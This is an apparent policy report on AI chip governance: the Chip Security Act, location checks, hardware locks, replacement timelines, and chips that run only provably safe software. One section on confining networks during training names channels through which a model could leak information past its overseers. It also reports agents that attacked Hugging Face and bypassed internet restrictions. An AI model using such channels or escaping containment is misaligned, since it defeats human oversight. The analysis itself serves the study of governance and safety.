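As of early December 2026, none of the laws or official proposals described here would require chips to block unverified software. The US Chip Security Act, the proposal closest to becoming law, addresses where exported chips are but not what software they run.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, but buyers have obtained some through other countries. In March 2026 prosecutors announced that two Americans and a Chinese national had plotted to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. That is about $283,000 per chip, closer to the price of a server with eight accelerators, so the plot may have involved many more chips. The same month, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super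 Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

The Act's sponsor is Bill Huizenga, a Republican member of the House of Representatives. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version for the annual defence bill in June. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every AI data-centre chip sent abroad. The mechanism has to show reliably whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a country such as China. It could be any of the following:

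- regular audits at the buyer's site
- regular statements from a US company, or another organisation the department trusts, that all the chips are accounted for
- a location check based on how quickly the chip replies to a trusted server
- some other method that the department finds convincing

In the bill's second option, "attestation" means a company's statement about its stock, not a device's report on its code. An exporter could satisfy the first two options without changing the chip.

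The amendment also lists things the Act does not direct the department to do, including requiring a kill switch or geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area), requiring physical changes to hardware for location checks, and applying the rules to chips inside the United States. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an earlier draft as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. The June 2026 wording is weaker. It says only that the Act doesn't direct the department to require such features, and it leaves the department's other export powers unchanged.

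The original bill, *Chip Security Act* (Huizenga, 2025), went somewhat further. It gave the department 180 days to require location checks and a year to study additional measures, including "workload verification methods", meaning ways to check what a chip is computing, and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) added the clause about kill switches two months later. The June 2026 text does not mention studying either one of those measures. It still requires the department to assess methods of preventing "unauthorized use", and lets it require improved mechanisms on exports later. A future administration might try to interpret that phrase to include software checks, though a check that stopped the chip would conflict with the kill-switch clause.

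The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not endorsed the measure. On 3 December the last senator whose consent the sponsors needed agreed to include it in the final defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, cites people familiar with the talks as saying the text had changed very little. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

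The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the Commerce Department $12 million up to 2031, for ten extra employees. The estimate doesn't include chipmakers' costs, because US budget law doesn't count the conditions of an export licence as a mandate on business.

### Executive action, voluntary promises and treaties

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips, which the Act would require by law. Since then the executive branch has relied more on controlling where chips may go. On 17 November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Chinese companies had used data centres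 there to train models on chips they couldn't buy at home.

Location checks do little about that kind of rental, since the chip is where its export licence says it should be. A separate proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department regulate such rentals.

| Measure | Legal force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | In the final defence bill, not yet law | Evidence that exported chips have not been diverted |
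| Commerce Department restrictions, November 2026 | Executive action | Limits on where advanced chips may be sent |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at AI companies |
| Nvidia's tracking requirement, November 2026 | Company policy | Location-tracking software at some cloud companies outside the United States |
| EU AI Act | Law | Reports from developers on models, including computing used in training |

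President Trump and six companies, including Nvidia, signed the White House accord, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police". Its reported terms cover companies' supervision of themselves, so an auditor might examine a company's software, but no chip would enforce the result. None of these measures requires proof about code or makes a chip check a program or a set of weights before running it.

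Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, wants to go further. In 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025), he also called for licences that expire and for international cooperation on licensing GPUs. He then co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, which does not require chips to block startup without a licence. He now plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would make each advanced chip verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Of these proposals, that bill would come closest to the licensing designs described earlier, which control whether a chip works and not what it computes.

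Treaty proposals come mostly from researchers and differ in how they would enforce the rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would bar states without certified AI regulation from importing advanced chips. This needs no lock on the chip, but it would no longer constrain an excluded state that could make good enough chips itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* and the flexHEG designers would instead rely on locks in the chips. These could apply to every member's chips, including those made domestically, but only if all the members trusted the locks.

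In Goldhaber and Omohundro's scenario, treaties rely on GPUs that run only "constrained models". Of the proposals, this comes closest to an international requirement for verified software. It would be the hardest to negotiate, because the parties would have to agree on what counts as a constrained model before they could discuss the hardware.

### Why the industry, China and supporters disagree

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says that in technical discussions, the reaction from Nvidia's representatives was "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). He says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm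 his account.

Other evidence supports him. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, points to working prototypes on H100s and to Nvidia's statement that software for location checks is "technically feasible to develop". It also objects to the trade associations' demand for validation "at a global deployment scale" before any requirement, since nobody can test a system globally without deploying it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software that can report where processors are, which makes it hard to maintain that location tracking is infeasible. The announcement doesn't settle whether such tracking is secure against an owner who wants to defeat it.

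The commercial objection is stronger. *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, in the Hindustan Times, reports executives' warnings that tracking rules would discourage export deals, and trade groups expect Chinese competitors to gain. Buyers may reasonably prefer a chip that does not report to a foreign government. Nvidia also plays down the problem the rules are meant to solve. According to Infobae, it called the diversion found so far insignificant compared with the computing power China already has.

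Nvidia objects to kill switches partly on security grounds. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argues that hackers and hostile states could exploit a built-in way to disable chips, and that including one would damage trust in American technology. This objection applies much more strongly to a licensing lock than to a location check, because someone who gained control of a licence authority could stop hospitals' computers, whereas someone who stole the keys to a location service could produce false locations. The objection is weaker for a chip that rejects unproved programs, since nobody outside needs to be able to turn that chip off, although someone would still control the updates to its rules.

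China's regulators treat such features as a threat. In July 2025 the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator's statement cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The regulator would have reason for concern even if that is true, because a chip that accepts firmware signed by an American company could gain new functions after the sale, and the company has to obey American law. To Beijing, a chip that can be controlled from the United States looks like a means of imposing sanctions. This is the main reason the flexHEG designers want public designs and shared control over updates.

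Supporters of on-chip controls think the controls could make export rules less restrictive. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, argues that governments could use them to restrict particular users or uses instead of banning sales to whole countries. It notes that many chips already have much of the necessary security technology, and argues that the controls need not involve secret monitoring or backdoors. Huizenga's original bill includes a similar benefit for buyers, since better security is expected to allow larger and quicker shipments to partner countries. The argument is good for countries that the United States wants as customers, but it gives China little reason to accept American controls, particularly now that, according to Eastland, Nvidia has stopped selling it the H200, the most advanced chip that US rules had allowed.

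### How long it would take to replace the chips

Congress can ask for location checks within a year because they can run as software on chips that already exist. A chip that checks its whole workload needs new hardware. The flexHEG designers estimate that companies would need 1 to 4 years to redesign their accelerators, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones:

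1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years at the fastest

4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years at the slowest

Work that started in January 2027 would therefore finish between the autumn of 2030 and the end of 2034. This range covers only engineering and replacement, not the time lawmakers would need to pass the rule or the longer time states would need to negotiate a treaty. A requirement for proofs would also have to wait until somebody had specified the software and proved that it meets the specification.

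Growth in the number of chips helps because new chips soon outnumber old ones. Suppose the world's installed AI computing power doubles every year, owners retire nothing, and every chip sold after a set date complies with the rule. Older chips would then provide half of the total after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. They would still provide 7–15% at the end of the designers' replacement period. If computing power tripled every year, older chips would provide a third of the total after one year and about 4% after three.

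But older chips remain just as powerful as their share of the world's computing power shrinks. At the speed assumed earlier, a million unrestricted H100s could together complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about seven hours, and 10,000 could do it in about a month. A rule that covered only new chips would therefore do little at first to constrain a developer who already had a large cluster. Regulators could try to add firmware locks to older chips or make owners register them, but an owner who intended to break the rule would have a strong reason to avoid both.

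The cost is even less certain than the timing, because nobody has built a flexHEG at scale and measured what it adds. Petrie and Aarne guess that a tolerable increase would be 1–2%, 5% or 20%, depending on political backing. For a cluster of 100,000 accelerators at an assumed $30,000 each, that would be $30–60 million, $150 million or $600 million.

These percentages would also affect competition. If compliance added 5% to the price of an American chip and a foreign rival had no such cost, the rival could win buyers who cared only about value for money, even if its chip had been up to about 5% worse value before the rule. At 20%, that initial gap in value could be considerably larger.

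### Where unrestricted chips could come from

Any announced deadline gives buyers time to stock up. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would have the department propose its rule within 270 days of enactment and finish it within a year, so exporters would see the details at least some weeks beforehand. Stockpiling would hardly matter for location checks, because Nvidia could add the software to chips it had already sold. A hardware rule that required a four-year redesign would give buyers years of notice. A company that normally buys 50,000 accelerators a year could double its orders in the final two years and enter the new period with 100,000 extra unrestricted chips. Limited factory capacity would restrain such stockpiling somewhat, as would the high price of chips that newer ones soon overtake. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to stockpile by applying the rule to use as well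 as sale, but enforcing it would then require finding the chips.

Smugglers would take unrestricted chips from wherever they remained legal. A location check could expose a missing chip, but Infobae notes that the Act would not let anyone switch the chip off. The same report cites a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that checks based on reply time would be the cheapest of the Act's options. Audits depend on what inspectors are shown, and the Washington Examiner describes another case in which defendants allegedly set up dummy servers. A chip that ran any approved program for anyone would be almost as useful after smuggling as before, whereas one that needed a licence would be less valuable to a smuggler if the lock worked.

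A chipmaker not bound by the rule could undermine it more than smugglers could, because it could keep producing chips. Huawei and other Chinese companies already design AI accelerators. If the United States restricted its own chips while those companies sold unrestricted ones, some buyers would switch, and their purchases would help pay for better Chinese chips. The Chip Security Act makes some allowance for this by having the Commerce Department compare foreign chips with American ones every year and letting it waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they put too great a burden on US competitiveness. A waiver would protect American companies, but it would also remove the safeguard when buyers have an alternative.

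The United States could instead try to stop Chinese chips from catching up. The MATCH Act, which is in the same defence package, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Supporters expect this to make it harder for China to develop competing chips, according to The Standard. The case for putting a rule in the chip depends on few places being able to make such chips, and equipment controls are an attempt to keep it that way. But the controls also give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, and if it succeeded, it would be outside any rule the United States imposed alone.

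Buyers could also combine chips that fall just below the threshold. US export rules adopted in 2023 use a score called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The main threshold is 4,800. If a maker offered an unrestricted chip that scored 4,000, about 40,000 of them would match the combined score of 10,000 H100s. If communication between chips slowed the larger cluster by 30%, its owner would need about 57,000. That would cost more in chips, electricity and space, so the threshold would slow the owner down, but a well-funded company or state might well accept the expense.

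### What counts as a "high-end" chip?

A score alone doesn't separate AI chips from ordinary ones very well. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, scores about 5,300, which is over the main threshold. The Chip Security Act leaves such cards out by covering only products designed or marketed for data centres, but this makes the definition depend partly on how the maker describes the product. As ordinary chips improve, more of them will exceed any fixed score, and regulators will have to choose between covering more ordinary computers and exempting chips that are powerful enough for AI work.

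Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because developers can reach the same result with less computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The next table applies those rates to a training run that needs 10,000 accelerators today, and shows how many of the same accelerators would be enough after the flexHEG designers' shortest and longest rollout times.

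| Computing needed halves every | After 3.7 years | After 7.9 years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | about 1,100 | about 90 |
| 8 months | about 210 | about 3 |
| 5 months | about 20 | fewer than 1 |

The last column shouldn't be taken literally. A large model has to fit in memory however efficient its training becomes, and nobody knows whether the trend will last another eight years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the measured gain to innovations that help more as training runs get larger, so developers with few chips have probably gained less than the average suggests.

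Even at the slowest rate in the table, a developer could repeat today's largest training runs with a ninth of the hardware by the time restricted chips had replaced most of the old ones. The developer might find enough unrestricted chips in storage, on the second-hand market or from another maker. Restricted hardware could still limit the largest runs at that point, since developers with compliant clusters would use the same algorithms to train stronger models. But it would be much less able to keep a particular capability out of reach. If a model with today's computing needs were already dangerous, regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to contain it, and each reduction would extend the rule to more ordinary computers and more owners with no interest in AI.

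Under the June 2026 text, the Commerce Department must routinely revise its definition of covered chips, but only to keep the rules confined to data-centre products. That suits a law against smuggling large shipments of expensive chips. A law meant to stop anyone from running a dangerous model would need a threshold based on the computing power such a model requires, and someone would have to remeasure that requirement whenever algorithms improved.

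## Whether new AI models could still be trained

A rule strict enough to keep dangerous programs off powerful chips might also stop developers from training new models. A reviewer of *Provably safe systems* raised this as the main objection to the plan. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on neural networks to discover better algorithms, but training a network requires running it before anyone has proved anything about it.

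The two-weight network shows how quickly a proof goes out of date. With weights 1 and −2, it gives an output of 1 for the inputs 3 and 1, so it answers the request. Suppose its developer wants it to decline and sets a target of −1. The error is 1 − (−1) = 2. A standard training step multiplies this error by each input and by a small step size, here 0.1, and subtracts the results from the weights:

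1 − 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.4

−2 − 0.1 × 2 × 1 = −2.2

The output is now 3 × 0.4 − 2.2 = −1, and the network declines. After one training step, any proof about the old network's answer no longer applies. Training a large model takes many thousands of these steps with billions of weights, and the chip has to run the network at every step to measure the error.

Whether the rule stops training depends on what it requires. If it covers only memory safety, one proof about the training program is enough, because the chip reads the weights as data. Training can continue, but the rule doesn't limit what the model learns to do. If the rule requires proof that the network behaves acceptably, the chip has to block training at the first step. Developers would also be unable to run a network that had failed its proof, so they would struggle to find out why it failed. The reviewer thought the paper played down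 this drawback.

Supporters could confine a neural network during training, exempt supervised laboratories, raise the requirements in stages, or use networks only to discover programs that people can verify.

### Confining a network while it trains

The reviewer suggested proving something about the training run instead of the network. The proof would show that no information about the network can get out except through the process that checks its safety. It would have to cover at least:

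- **The training program.** It must treat the network's outputs as numbers to score, never as instructions to execute.
- **Every machine in the run.** This includes the accelerators, CPUs, switches, storage and drivers, since a gap in one of them could let information out.
- **Whatever people read.** Engineers follow error figures, logs and samples of the model's output.
- **Physical channels.** Timing can carry information, and even seL4's proof leaves it out.
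- **The exit.** Some program must decide when the finished weights may leave.

If people supervise a training run, some information must get out, so a proof could at best limit the amount. Engineers who see one 32-bit error figure for each of a million steps receive 32 million bits, or 4 megabytes, which is equivalent to several novels in plain text. What people read matters because Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be able to manipulate humans through persuasion, bribery or blackmail.

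Confinement is easiest to imagine for the early training of a language model, when the network learns to predict the next word in a fixed collection of text. Data goes in, weights and a few figures come out, and the network takes no actions. Later, developers often train models to complete tasks by running programs, searching the web and using other services. The model's output is then a command that another system carries out. The proof would have to cover all those systems or define which requests are harmless, and even a search query can carry a message out. A developer could put copies of the tools inside the barrier, but the model would then learn from a limited imitation of the world it is meant to work in.

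Ordinary barriers around such models have already failed. OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, an incident it describes in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. In September an agent in an OpenAI training run reached an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. These failures make a barrier that has been proved to work more attractive, but they also suggest that it would have to cover a lot.

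Even if a new network were perfectly confined during training, developers would have no proof of how it behaves once finished. If the rules strictly required such proof, developers could never release the network from confinement.

### Exemptions and gradual rules

Governments could let a few supervised laboratories train unproved networks, much as they let secure laboratories handle dangerous pathogens. A licence could restrict the exempt chips to one building and a set amount of computing. This is probably the easiest answer to put into practice, but the highly capable AI systems that Tegmark and Omohundro fear would first run in these laboratories. Supervision would therefore replace proof where, by their argument, proof is most needed.

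Exemptions would also favour the companies that can already afford the largest training runs. Tegmark and Omohundro warn of regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over their regulators. They argue that no amount of technical safety work would be enough if the first company to build superintelligence captured its national government.

The proposal would allow regulators to phase in the rules, because it requires proof that programs meet "risk-commensurate" specifications. Regulators might require memory safety first, then confinement, and finally limits on behaviour. Training would continue under the memory rules and become harder under the confinement rules. It would stop when the behavioural rules took effect, unless someone had learned by then how to prove that large networks meet them. Regulators could postpone each stage until developers could meet it, but the rules would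 then be based on what people can prove instead of what is dangerous.

### Discovering algorithms with networks and deploying programs

Tegmark and Omohundro propose to use neural networks only for discovery and to deploy verified programs extracted from them, so their approach depends on how well extraction works.

The verified binary adder described earlier came from a larger experiment by Tegmark's group. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a running memory, and looked for the smallest network that could do each task. For binary addition, the memory states fell into four tight clusters, which the software interpreted as two bits, one for the current digit of the answer and one for the carry. The software then tabulated how each state led to the next and searched for a short formula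 that fitted the table. The method produced correct Python programs for 32 of 62 tasks, such as adding the last few numbers in a list, but failed on addition in bases 3 to 7. No task needed a memory of more than 81 numbers.

By 2026 researchers had extended extraction to transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer whose parts either copy a single value or do simple arithmetic. The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers. The program for binary addition was 99% accurate, so it can't be proved to add correctly.

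Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, tried to translate small transformers of an ordinary design, with one to four layers, into RASP, a programming language that mirrors how transformers compute. An exact translation of one four-layer model, which finds the most frequent character in a string, would have taken 16,201,616 lines. Removing everything that made little difference to the output left a three-line program that counts the characters. The researchers succeeded on 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks and 9 of 17 artificial languages. They counted a program as successful if it agreed with the network on at least 90% of random samples, which is far short of a proof. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, because its training data is so varied.

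Proofs about a trained network itself cover even less. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) proved that the relevant parts of a model with about 8,000 weights choose the right closing quotation mark or bracket for all 128 inputs in each task. Llama 3.1 405B has about 50 million times as many weights. Somani also proved the quotation-mark result for 1,280 prompts in a model the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but had to replace some of the model's parts with short programs, so the proof doesn't apply to the original. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that proof methods still work only on small models because they are hard to scale up.

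A network is easier to prove things about if it was designed for that purpose. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of small networks from plain-language specifications, without training. They proved 12 of 15 networks exactly correct for every input in a stated range, one after fixing a wrong constant. The largest, which detects check in chess, has about 195,000 weights. Most of the networks use small whole numbers or simple binary fractions, so the chip's arithmetic never rounds and the proof holds for the calculation the chip actually performs. But these networks implement rules that people already know, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that an ordinary program is simpler for a rule used on its own.

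Extraction has advanced since 2024, but all these tasks are narrow, and most have a short algorithm that people already knew. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge. He notes that people can write down a modest part of what they know, whereas cats can't write code. None of these experiments tests the conjecture, because separate tools did the extracting rather than the networks themselves. Even if he is right, someone must first train the intelligent network on powerful chips, so his plan also needs confinement or an exemption.

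### A researcher's day under the rule

Much of AI research consists of running programs that don't work yet. Suppose a researcher is writing a faster kernel and changes it 40 times in a day. If each version takes 30 seconds to compile, the researcher waits a total of 20 minutes. An automatic prover that needs another five minutes per version would add 3 hours and 20 minutes. If an outside office takes one working day to approve each version, the same work takes eight weeks.

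Some versions would never get a proof. In the 2025 tests, the best single model proved 89% of existing Dafny programs. At that rate, about four of the 40 versions would go unproved even if all were sound. Debugging would also be a problem, because researchers often need to run a faulty program to see what goes wrong, and a rule that required correct results would forbid that. Tuning software would add to the number of programs that need proofs, because it compiles many variants of a kernel to find the fastest.

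Regulators could reduce the burden by choosing a different kind of check.

| Check | What a new kernel needs | What the check guarantees | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of signed programs | Approval from the signer | Only that the signer approved it | Possible with an approved training program, but slow for anyone who changes the code |
| Proved sandbox | Nothing | The program stays within its memory and permitted connections | Possible, including with new code and changing weights |
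| Proof for each program | A new proof | Whatever the specification says | Possible under memory rules, blocked by rules about behaviour |

A sandbox is an enclosed area in which a program can run without affecting anything outside. Its designers would prove once that it confines any program run in it, so researchers could work almost as they do now, though the checks might slow the chip. A sandbox is the most practical choice for research and could be part of the confined training run described above, but it provides no check on the answers that people take out of it.

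Supporters of separate proofs can reply that a chip need not check the same proof twice. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to build large libraries of subroutines, each with its own proof. The chip could store the hash of every subroutine that had passed. If a program used 50 of them and a researcher changed one, only that subroutine and the way it fits with the rest would need new proofs. This would help a company that runs the same model every day more than it would help researchers. One proved matrix-multiplication kernel works with any weights, but the library wouldn't contain the code that researchers are still changing. A stricter safety policy would also require new proofs for old code.

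### Small developers and open-weight models

A proof would cost a small developer as much as a large one. If a proof for a new training system cost $2 million, it would take 0.2% of a $1 billion budget but 40% of a $5 million one. Shared libraries would reduce this difference. Tegmark and Omohundro consider some of the expense desirable because it would make AI sellers invest in safety, as drug companies do when they pay for clinical trials.

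Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, are one of the few ways for poorer countries to build their own AI capacity. He cites a finding that only 30 countries host public cloud regions with GPUs, and an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance. In his view, restricting these models without offering a supervised alternative would increase dependence on a few foreign providers and push other users towards unmonitored channels.

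If chips ran only weights on an approved list, a ministry that adapted a large model to a local language would need new approval for every version. Smaller models could fall outside the rule, because many run on consumer hardware.

Gomes sees hardware controls as a way to keep open models available. Developers could release weights widely if chips attested to how people used them, and a chip could limit the computing available to jobs without attestation. Tegmark and Omohundro go further, claiming that nobody could misuse an open model in ways the hardware forbids. Both arguments are reasonable for large training runs but weaker for small changes to a model. Gomes himself cites a test in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. A computing limit would hardly affect a job of that size, and blocking its result would require either an approved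 list or a formal definition of misuse.

Whoever approves software could also favour some developers over others. A signer can reject a rival's program without giving a reason. Proofs have an advantage over signatures here because a proof checker applies the same rule to everyone. But whoever writes the rule then holds that power, and a large company could press for a specification that its own software already meets.

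### How long might a pause last?

The reviewer guessed that if insurers demanded proofs of safety for advanced GPUs, AI progress would pause for roughly 1 to 10 years. The reviewer did not know whether the pause would end because developers had found the proofs or because governments could no longer enforce the rule. A pause caused by new chips would begin late, because replacing the old ones would take years.

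The same reviewer estimated about a 50% chance that the strategy would greatly reduce the risk from AI if the whole world required it. Both figures are one person's judgement and were not calculated. The second also depends on a degree of international coordination that the reviewer found hard to imagine.
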